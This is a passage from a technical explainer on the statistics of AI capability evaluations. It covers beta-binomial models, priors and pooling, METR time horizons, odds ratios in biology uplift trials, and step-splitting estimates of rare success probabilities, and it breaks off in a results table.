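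A beta-binomial model handles this by giving each combination of AI model and task its own success probability. That probability is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters pφ and (1 − p)φ, where p is the average from the regression. The smaller φ is, the more the probabilities bunch near 0 and 1. With p at 30% and φ at 1, ten attempts all fail 38% of the time and all succeed 7% of the time. As φ grows, the beta-binomial approaches the binomial.

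φ also determines how much information repeated attempts at a task add. The outcomes of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 1/(1 + φ). At φ = 1, ten attempts at one task provide about as much information on the category's average as 1.8 attempts at separate tasks, though they still count as ten for estimating the success probability on that one task.

Luettgau and colleagues compared statistical models using WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy that penalises flexibility. The beta-binomial model with reasoning effort scored better than two binomial models, one with reasoning effort and one without. Its advantage over the binomial model with reasoning effort is good evidence for the beta-binomial. The other comparison changes both the type of model and whether it includes reasoning effort, so it can't show by itself that reasoning effort matters, although the estimated effects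 suggest it does. Luettgau and colleagues recommend beta-binomial models for agentic evaluations in general.

### Overlapping intervals and equivalence

HiBayES also includes a rule for comparing two AI models by their 95% highest-density intervals. If the intervals don't overlap, the models differ. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models perform equivalently. Luettgau and colleagues present the ability to find equivalence as an advantage over significance tests, which can't support a finding of no difference.

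The equivalence part of the rule doesn't work. Suppose one model succeeds in 150 of 500 attempts and another in 5 of 10. With a flat prior on p, the intervals are 26% to 34% and 23% to 77%. The first lies inside the second, so the models count as equivalent under the rule, but the posterior probability that the second model is at least 10 percentage points better is about 75%. The second interval is wide because the evaluator made only ten attempts, and the rule treats that lack of data as evidence of similarity.

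It also fails in the other direction. If two models succeed 5,000 and 5,010 times in 10,000 attempts each, their intervals have the same width, but one is shifted by a tenth of a percentage point. The intervals overlap only partly, so the verdict is "inconclusive", although the models are about as close as an evaluation could show.

A sounder method is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then calculate the posterior probability that the true difference is smaller. The evaluator has to choose a scale for that margin, because an increase of two percentage points is trivial at 50% but triples a success probability of 1%.

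### What a prior on log-odds assumes

A prior that looks mild on the log-odds scale can imply strong assumptions about probabilities. Normal(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, appears throughout HiBayES. Used directly as the prior for a task's log-odds, it would put 95% of its weight on success probabilities between about 12% and 88%. The wider Normal(0, 10), which an evaluator might choose in order to assume less, puts about 65% of its weight on probabilities below 1% or above 99%.

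If a task's true success probability is 1 in 1,000, fifty attempts will probably all fail, as they did for task A. The table shows what an evaluator would then conclude from each of the two priors, and from a third prior for someone who expects hard tasks.

| Prior on log-odds | 95% of its weight | Simulated tasks with 0 of 50 | Median for p after 0 of 50 | 95% interval after 0 of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
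| Normal(0, 1) | 12% to 88% | 1 in 1,800 | 5.3% | 1.7% to 13% |
| Normal(0, 10) | practically 0% to 100% | 1 in 3 | 0.006% | practically 0% to 2% |
| Normal(−5, 2) | 0.01% to 25% | 3 in 5 | 0.25% | 0.01% to 2.8% |

With a Normal(0, 1) prior on the log-odds, fifty straight failures give an estimate above 5% and an interval that excludes the true success probability, 1 in 1,000. The log-odds of 1 in 1,000 are −6.9, nearly seven standard deviations from the prior's centre, and fifty attempts are far too few to outweigh the prior. With a Normal(0, 10) prior, the interval includes the true value, but the median is about 1 in 18,000. That figure comes almost entirely from the prior, because fifty failures cannot distinguish it from 1 in 1,000.

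A prior predictive check, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend, would reveal both problems before the evaluator runs any attempts. The evaluator draws log-odds from the prior, converts them to probabilities, simulates fifty attempts for each, and looks at the success counts. Under Normal(0, 1), only about one in 1,800 simulated tasks has no successes, so an evaluator who expects several such tasks can see that the prior is wrong. Under Normal(0, 10), about two-thirds of simulated tasks are all failures or all successes.

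The check should use the whole regression, because the priors on its terms add up. In the GAIA regression, the separate priors on the model, difficulty and task effects together give a single task's log-odds a standard deviation of more than 2. This puts 95% of the prior weight on success probabilities between roughly 1% and 99%. The combined prior is much more reasonable for GAIA than one would expect from any single Normal(0, 1) term, though it is still centred on 50%.

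### Pooling and tasks with no successes

Partial pooling partly replaces a hand-chosen prior with one learned from other tasks. If the other tasks in task A's category have log-odds averaging −3.5 (about 3%) with a standard deviation of 0.7, task A's fifty failures give a median estimate of about 1.8%. The estimate is above zero because attempts at similar tasks sometimes succeed, and below 3% because all fifty attempts at task A failed.

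This is a good estimate if task A is typical of its category. Among many such tasks, some will show no successes by bad luck, and pooling corrects for that on average. Pooling helps most when the evaluator has many comparable tasks with a few attempts at each, or wants to predict success at a new task from the same category.

Pooling is misleading if task A differs in kind from the others, for instance because it needs a step the model can't do. If its true probability of success is 1 in 1,000, the pooled estimate is 18 times too high. A category with two peaks, like GAIA, causes a related problem because a single normal distribution is centred between the peaks, where there are few tasks.

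For safety, underestimating a success probability is worse than overestimating it. Suppose task B is grouped with tasks the model almost always fails, with log-odds averaging −6 (about 0.25%) and a standard deviation of 1. Pooling lowers the estimate for task B from 4% to about 1%. The lower estimate is an improvement if the two successes were flukes, but they might also be the first sign of a skill that the other tasks don't test. When a task matters in its own right, the evaluator should report its unpooled interval next to the pooled one and read the transcripts of the successes.

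### Other link functions

The logit is a convention, and other functions also turn a sum of effects into a valid probability. The probit, which uses the normal distribution's cumulative curve, would be the natural choice if success depended on whether many small, independent influences added up to more than some threshold. The complementary log-log link suits repeated attempts, as the first section explained. Unlike the logit and probit, it treats success and failure asymmetrically.

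In the table, the three are matched to agree at 20% and 80%. Each row gives the logit's value on the left, followed by the corresponding values from the other two.

| Logit | Probit | Complementary log-log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0014% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 0.26% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 99% | 99.7% | over 99.999% |

Between 10% and 90%, the logit, probit and complementary log-log links differ by at most about five percentage points, and an evaluator would need a lot of data to tell them apart. They differ much more at very low probabilities. Where the logit predicts 1 in 1,000, the probit predicts about 1 in 73,000 and the complementary log-log about 1 in 230. If an evaluator fits a curve to tasks with moderate success rates and uses it to estimate the probability of success on a much harder task, the estimate therefore depends mostly on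 the choice of link. Only successes and failures on very hard tasks can show which link is right there.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known statistic built on this kind of regression. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the difficulty of a software task is the time that a human expert needs for it. METR fits

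log-odds of success = β(log h − log t)

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are estimated separately for each AI model. When t equals h the log-odds are 0, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the steepness of the curve. AISI's figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cyber tasks is the same kind of number at 80% success.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a β of about 0.6. A four-hour task then has log-odds of 0.6 × log(12/4) = 0.66, or a 66% chance of success, and a one-minute task has a 98% chance.

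The equation has no task effect, so it gives every four-hour task the same probability, 66%, although real tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The shape of the curve also affects the estimated time horizons. METR (2026) points out in a research note that the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. These failures are so improbable under a steep curve that fitting them flattens the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was strictly better performance. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2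 hours.

Until March 2026, METR's software had an accidental prior with a similar effect. It penalised steep slopes, which is mathematically the same as putting a normal prior on β centred on zero. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR also tried about a dozen other fits. One used a Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails than the logistic. Another capped success at 99.5%, and others used a beta-binomial model or flexible curves. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable alternatives, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Both ranges are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is often a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. Estimating a separate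 slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

### The October 2026 re-analysis

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used that shared-slope curve as their baseline and tried to improve on it for METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their first alternative keeps the logit but replaces log t with a flexible, always-increasing function of log t, shared by all the AI models. Their second is a full item-response model in which each task has a hidden difficulty that depends on its human time, its family of related tasks and a random effect. The number of successful attempts follows a beta-binomial distribution.

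The beta-binomial was needed because attempts at the same task agree more often than the baseline predicts. Under the baseline, about 60% of the sets of attempts should be unanimous, but 83% are.

They judged the fits on task families left out of the fitting, using proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best average score when they state the probabilities they believe. Choosing among these rules is similar to choosing a scale. The log score is −log of the probability given to what happened, so the penalty for a failure is 2.3 if the forecast probability of success was 90% and 6.9 if it was 99.9%. Under the Brier score, which is the squared error, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.998. The log score therefore penalizes mistakes in the tails much more heavily. A third type of score counts only predictions on the wrong side of a chosen level, such as 50%, and so tests the time horizon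 directly. Combining these scores with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 measures.

Both alternatives scored better than the baseline on all 12, and the baseline scored better than METR's original method on 11. But for most individual AI models, the gain from the second alternative was too small to distinguish from noise.

The logistic curve fits poorly mainly for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. These tasks are about equally hard for AI models, so the true curve is nearly flat in that range, while the logistic curve keeps sloping. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three fits are nearly the same.

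A capability threshold set at a time horizon of ten minutes would fall in the flat region, where a slight improvement could carry a model well past it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting estimated abilities as an alternative. After rescaling, these match METR's published horizons almost exactly, so METR's trend may be a better record of ability than of human time.

The human times also contain errors. When METR (2026) introduced this set of tasks, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation.

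A good fit also doesn't show why success falls with length. Some analysts have read the curve as a survival curve, in which a model that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail later. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less could equally come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, with the rate differing between tasks. This includes the curve for Opus 4.6, which has β near 0.6. Repeated attempts at each task can help distinguish the two explanations, but only if we assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps shared by both versions.

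Extrapolation is risky at both ends of the curve. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Difficulty may not keep rising linearly with log time beyond the longest tasks tested. At the other end, METR (2026) estimates in a note on the limits of time horizons that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them broken or mislabelled. The logistic formula will give a 99% horizon from any fitted h and β, but with the present data that number would come from the assumed shape of the curve.

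## Averaging across tasks and comparing models

A fitted regression gives a success probability for each task, but readers of an evaluation usually want one number per AI model and a measure of how much better one model is than another. Both require averaging across tasks, and both results depend on whether the evaluator averages probabilities or log-odds.

### Averaging before or after converting

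In the invented evaluation, the success rates on tasks A, B and C are 0%, 4% and 96%, and their mean is 33%. To average on the log-odds scale, we again add half a success and half a failure to each task's counts, because task A's rate is zero. The log-odds are then −4.62, −2.97 and 2.97. Their mean is −1.54, which converts back to about 18%.

The gap comes from the shape of the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%, so below 50% it bends upwards. At log-odds of −2, for example, the probability is 12%. One unit higher it is 27%, and one unit lower it is 5%. Those two probabilities average 16%, which is more than 12%. The added halves don't explain the gap, since the mean probability is still 34% with them included.

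By Jensen's inequality, if the conversion curve bends upwards, converting the values and then averaging them gives a result at least as high as averaging first and then converting. If the curve bends downwards, the result is at most as high. If the tasks' log-odds are spread symmetrically around their mean, the mean probability is closer to 50% than the probability that corresponds to the mean log-odds.

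If someone picks one of the three tasks at random and the model attempts it once, the chance of success is about 33%. The 18% is the success probability on a hypothetical task of average difficulty, measured in log-odds. This figure can be useful for placing models on a scale of ability. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution, it is also the success probability on the median task, but here the median task is B, at 4%, and none of the three tasks is near 18%.

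The 18% is also sensitive to the amount added to task A's zero successes. The log-odds of tasks B and C cancel exactly, so the mean log-odds is a third of task A's. Adding one success and one failure gives 21%, and adding a twentieth of each gives 9%. The mean probability stays between 33% and 34% in all these cases.

The same mistake is possible with repeated attempts. If we treat the observed rates as the true success probabilities, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 0% for task A, 34% for task B and practically 100% for task C, for an average of 45%. An evaluator who starts from the average success rate of 33% and calculates 1 − (1 − 0.33)^10 gets 98%, which would be correct only if all three tasks had the same success probability.

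### Averaging from a fitted model

Software for fitting hierarchical models reports an average log-odds, which is easy to convert to a probability and mistake for the mean success probability across tasks. Suppose the fitted average is −3 and the task effects have a standard deviation of 2. Converting −3 gives 4.7%, but the mean success probability across such tasks is 13%.

To get the 13%, the evaluator simulates several thousand tasks. For each one, the evaluator draws a random effect from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, adds −3, and converts the total to a probability. The evaluator then averages these probabilities. In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator repeats this for each posterior draw of the average and the standard deviation, and the percentiles of the resulting means give a credible interval. To average over the tasks actually tested, the evaluator uses their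 estimated effects instead of simulating new ones.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) tested the shortcut of setting centre effects to zero in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*. They simulated patients in 100 medical centres and predicted risks for patients at centres the model had not seen. With the shortcut, the predictions became worse as the centres differed more. When differences between centres made up 30% of the variation on the log-odds scale, the highest level they tried, the average predicted risk was too low and the predictions were too spread out. Averaging over the distribution of centre effects fixed both problems.

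That 30% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2. A standard deviation of 2 corresponds to 55%, so AI evaluations with very mixed tasks can have larger errors than any in the simulation. Pavlou and colleagues also tested an approximation that divides the average log-odds by √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the random effects. It needs no simulation and gives 12.5% for the example above, close to the correct 13%.

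### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The 33% average needs an interval, whose width depends on what the tasks represent. If A, B and C are the only tasks of interest, the uncertainty comes only from the limited number of attempts, and the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. If they are a sample from a larger set of possible attacks, a different sample could have given a very different average, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the three success rates divided by √3, or 31 points. Treating the 150 attempts as independent draws gives 3.8 points, which is wrong in both cases.

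In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguished benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). They compared ways of estimating each, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages).

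The simplest method averages the results over the n questions and divides their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. The method the report calls regression-free also uses plain averages, but with several attempts at each question and a standard error suited to the type of accuracy. The third method is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), the kind of regression described in the previous section, with random effects for each question's difficulty.

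In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's intervals were much wider than the regression-free method's, because the simple method counts differences between questions as uncertainty even when the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple method's intervals were valid but the widest. Extra attempts per question made the regression-free intervals narrower, and the GLMM's were narrower still. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider overall, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

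The GLMM is more precise because it makes more assumptions, typically that question difficulties are normally distributed and that one model's advantage over another, in log-odds, is the same on every question. NIST recommends GLMMs as one promising approach, provided that evaluators disclose the assumptions, some of which they can check against the data. These checks are informative with hundreds of exam questions, but they have little power with a dozen cyber tasks whose success rates are bunched near 0% and 100%. A narrow interval may then mostly reflect the assumed normal distribution.

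Generalized accuracy also requires the tested tasks to be a fair sample from a population of similar tasks. Evaluators build attack exercises that fit their budget and can be scored automatically. The average over "similar" exercises may therefore leave out the attacks that matter most, and no standard error accounts for this.

The GLMM can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, results were more consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more between questions. This difference would matter a lot for a dangerous capability, because retrying helps a model that succeeds inconsistently at every task but not one that always solves 83% of tasks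 and never solves the rest.

On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. An evaluator who relies on human judgement to choose "hard" tasks may therefore not get tasks that are hard for AI models.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Suppose a successor model also makes 50 attempts at each task and succeeds 0, 8 and 49 times. Its average is 38%, up 4.7 percentage points. If the tasks are a sample, each model's average has a standard error of about 30 points, and treating the two averages as independent gives their difference a standard error of 44 points. But both models attempted the same tasks. The evaluator can subtract task by task, which gives gains of 0, 12 and 2 points, and calculate the standard error from the spread of the gains. It is then 3.7 points, because the subtraction removes the variation in difficulty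 that the models share. (With three tasks, even this figure is rough.)

The three common measures of gain on a single task are the difference between the two success probabilities, their ratio, and the ratio of their odds (the odds ratio).

| Change in success probability | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 3% | 2 points | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 points | 1.04 | 1.08 |
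| 97% to 99% | 2 points | 1.02 | 3.06 |
| 10% to 50% | 40 points | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 50% to 90% | 40 points | 1.80 | 9.00 |

The difference gives the number of extra successes, 20 per thousand attempts for each of the first three changes. The ratio shows that successes became three times as common in the first case and hardly more common in the other two. The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Going from 97% to 99% barely changes the number of successes but removes two-thirds of the failures.

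Like log-odds, the odds ratio treats successes and failures symmetrically and works from any starting probability, whereas a 50% chance cannot be tripled. However, readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, with or without access to language models. Their abstract reports that novices with the models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with the models were right about 3.4 times as often. If accuracy without the models had been 50%, the same odds ratio would have meant 81% accuracy with them, an increase of only 1.6 times.

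The scale can also change which benchmark shows the larger gain. Zhang and colleagues found that language models increased novices' success rate from 5.1% to 27.7% on a virology troubleshooting test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about handling human pathogens. The gain is larger on the virology test as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0) but larger on the pathogen test as a difference (31 percentage points against 23). It's therefore best to report the success rates with and without the model, so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

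### Why odds ratios do not average across groups

Suppose an AI tool raises the success probability from 10% to 50% for beginners and from 50% to 90% for experienced attackers. The odds ratio is 9 in both groups. If the groups are the same size, the overall success probability rises from 30% to 70%, which is an odds ratio of only 5.4.

This result is another effect of Jensen's inequality, because the overall odds come from averaged probabilities, and averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging log-odds. The arithmetic is correct, and nothing is wrong with the data. Confounding, in which a difference between the groups being compared distorts the result, isn't the cause either, since both groups have the same size with and without the tool. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) stresses that this problem is separate from confounding.

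Differences and ratios do not have this problem. The difference is 40 points in each group and overall. The ratios of 5 and 1.8 combine to 2.33, their average when each group is weighted by its share of the successes without the tool. Statisticians call such measures collapsible. Odds ratios are not collapsible, a finding that *Rothman diagrams* (2023) credits to work from 1981. The paper gives an example in which the odds ratio is 1.537 in each of two age groups but can be as low as 1.229 in the combined population. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) explains that when the odds ratio is the same in every group, the combined one is always closer to 1.

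The gap grows as the groups' starting probabilities move apart, which *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates with a worked example. This is a problem for AI evaluations, where many tasks have success probabilities near 0% or 100%. If the two starting probabilities are 1% and 90%, an odds ratio of 9 in each group becomes 1.4 overall.

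One way to keep the odds ratio at 9 is to average the odds geometrically, which is equivalent to averaging log-odds. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) develops this approach. For the beginners and experienced attackers, the average odds are 1/3 without the tool and 3 with it, so the odds ratio is again 9. But those odds correspond to success rates of 25% and 75%, while 30% and 70% of attackers actually succeed.

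If an evaluator fits a hierarchical model and finds that a successor's advantage is 1.5 log-odds on every task, the odds ratio on each task is 4.5. But if the task effects have a standard deviation of 2, the odds ratio calculated from average success probabilities is only about 2.6, using the approximation that Pavlou and colleagues tested. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 4.5 and 2.6 from the same data.

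*Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) distinguishes conditional from marginal effects of medical treatments. A conditional effect compares outcomes for a given type of patient, while a marginal effect compares average probabilities across the population. On the log-odds scale, the two differ even when the conditional effect is the same for every type of patient. For AI evaluations, the conditional odds ratio is better for predicting performance on a task whose starting probability is known, and the marginal comparison is better for estimating total successes. A difference between average probabilities gives that total more directly than an odds ratio does.

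### A laboratory trial on three scales

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how much the scale can affect what a real result appears to show. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier language models. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. The main outcome was completing all three of the tasks that together model the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

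| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.78 (0.20 to 3.0) |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.79 (0.92 to 3.5) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.82 (0.35 to 1.9) |
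| Virus production | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 1.65 (0.67 to 4.1) |
| RNA quantification | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 1.65 (0.51 to 5.3) |

The differences, the ratios and their 95% intervals come from the paper. It gives no odds ratios for these outcomes, so the last column is calculated from the counts. The standard error of each log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts (successes and failures in both groups).

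For the main outcome, the difference looks reassuring because even the upper end of its interval is only 7 extra successes per hundred novices. The ratio looks much less reassuring because its interval runs from a three-quarters reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The interval for the odds ratio runs up to 3.0, and a reader who mistakes it for a ratio of probabilities will think the data allow the probability of success to triple. All three intervals include zero effect, and none shows that the relative effect is negligible.

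The researchers chose the trial's sample size on the assumption that language models would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a difference of 21.6 points, a ratio of 2.1 and an odds ratio of 2.9. The results clearly rule out the planned difference, but the intervals for the ratio and odds ratio include the planned values. Completion was much rarer than expected in both groups, so even a doubling would have added only a few successes. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to finish the sequence, but poor evidence on whether the models doubled a small chance of finishing. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2.

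The scale also affects which task shows the most benefit. Cell culture has the largest difference and the largest odds ratio, while RNA quantification has the largest ratio, based on 8 successes against 5.

After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks on the log-odds scale, with an effect for each participant's skill. They then simulated each participant's results and calculated ratios from the simulated successes. This is the right order because it avoids reporting a conditional odds ratio that readers could mistake for an overall one. For the three core tasks, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

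The raw ratio was 0.79, so pooling reversed the direction of the estimate. This is possible because the language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled model used those results to adjust an outcome with only nine successes. The adjustment is reasonable if language models help about equally with different laboratory tasks. Cross-validation only slightly favoured pooling across tasks over not pooling, so the data provide little support for that assumption.

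The predicted ratio for a typical new task of this kind was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers conclude that average uplift per task is probably modest and unlikely to exceed a factor of 2.6. That limit applies to a typical task and to mid-2025 models, so the effect on a particular task could be larger.

### When an average hides the task that matters

An average works well when the tasks are interchangeable examples of one threat, but it can mislead when success at a single task would be dangerous by itself. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards once a model's success probability reaches 50%. The invented model's average of 33% would not trigger them, even though the model succeeds at task C almost every time. Adding three more tasks as hard as task A would cut the average to 17% without making the model any safer.

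A large average gain can also hide a task with no gain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants did no better with language models on the benchmark that involved planning the construction of a novel biological agent, averaging 53% with them and 58% without. This result is hard to interpret because both groups received the paper describing the method behind the task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the work that a language model would have helped with.

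Averaging success rates is wrong if the tasks are stages of one project. In the laboratory trial, the language-model group's success rates on the three core tasks were 69%, 16% and 18%, which average 34%, but only 5% of the group completed all three. Multiplying the rates gives 2%, which is too low because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. To estimate the chance of completing a project, an evaluator needs to count the people or attempts that got through every stage.

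Even a single task's success rate can obscure where people failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the trial's molecular cloning task using the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In the original coding, 56 people in the language-model group had requested the correct materials and 12 had completed the task, which suggested that most of them failed at the hands-on stage. But many had requested several DNA fragments, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

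This changes the forecast for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, the group's success rate would have been about 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, we could not have told from the original 16% alone that better advice might double the success rate.

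If an evaluator reports the highest of many noisy success rates instead of the average, that rate will usually be higher than the model's true success probability on that task. For example, if a model has a 4% success probability on each of 20 tasks and makes 50 attempts at each, there is a 63% chance that it will succeed in 10% or more of its attempts on at least one task. An evaluator who singles out a task because of its high success rate should estimate its success probability from fresh attempts only.

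## Estimating probabilities too small to observe directly

If the model's true success probability on task A is 1 in 10,000, fifty attempts have a 99.5% chance of all failing, and even 10,000 attempts have a 37% chance of all failing. The upper bound after fifty failures is 5.8%, whether the true probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a probability is well below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

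A precise estimate requires many successes. The standard error of a success rate, as a share of the true success probability p, is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of successes. To reduce it to 10%, an evaluator needs about 100 successes, or a million attempts if p is 1 in 10,000. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the budget for AISI's 32-step attack, a million attempts would use 100 trillion tokens.

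Probabilities too small to observe directly still matter when a model is widely used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a model that responded harmfully to one message in a million would do so about 2,500 times a day.

Indirect estimates of p are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, so researchers usually state them as orders of magnitude. For example, a log10 p of −4 ± 1 means that p is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

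### Splitting a task into steps

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate small success probabilities for AI agents, and Højmark and colleagues tested both later that year. One is to split the task into steps that the model must complete in order. The evaluator estimates the probability of completing each step, given that the earlier ones are complete, and multiplies these probabilities.

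Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 1 in 20 chance of success, so the probability p of completing the task is 1 in 400. If the evaluator makes 100 full attempts, about 95 fail at the first step and give no information about the second. There is a 78% chance that all 100 fail. The evaluator could instead make 100 attempts at each step, starting the second step with the first already completed, for about the same total effort. Both steps would almost always have some successes, and the standard error of the estimate would fall from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

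The advantage is larger when p is smaller. In the table, p is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator makes 1,000 attempts at each of several equally hard steps.

| Steps | Chance of passing each step | Standard error as a share of p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 316% |
| 2 | 1% | 46% |
| 4 | 10% | 19% |
| 8 | 32% | 13% |
| 16 | 56% | 11% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few splits. Højmark and colleagues also prove that splitting never increases the variance, as long as the task consists of these steps.

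For task A, an evaluator might define four steps, make 50 attempts at each, and see 20, 10, 5 and 2 successes. The product of the four success rates is 0.032%, or about 1 in 3,100, which is −3.5 as a base-10 logarithm. On the log scale, the steps' variances add, which gives a rough 95% interval of 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 560. More than half of the variance comes from the last step because it had only two successes, so further attempts should go to that step. If any step has no successes, the estimate is again zero. Phuong and colleagues combined the steps with a Bayesian calculation, which avoids the zero but makes the answer depend heavily on the prior for that step.

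Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks that involved running code, working through files and solving puzzles. They chose tasks whose steps depend on one another, which favours the method. The models were GPT-4o and, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5. For each task they compared the method's estimate, based on 100 attempts per step, with the success rate in 100 full attempts. They scored the full attempts with strict grading, which required the right answer at every step, in order, and with outcome grading, which required only the right final answer. Six of the ten tasks are shown here.

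| Task (number of steps) | Full attempts, strict | Step-by-step estimate (upper end of interval) | Full attempts, outcome only | Estimate from expert bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a script twice (2) | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program (2) | 30% | 36% (45%) | 40% | 5% |
| Write three linked scripts (3) | 72% | 67% (75%) | 76% | 14% |
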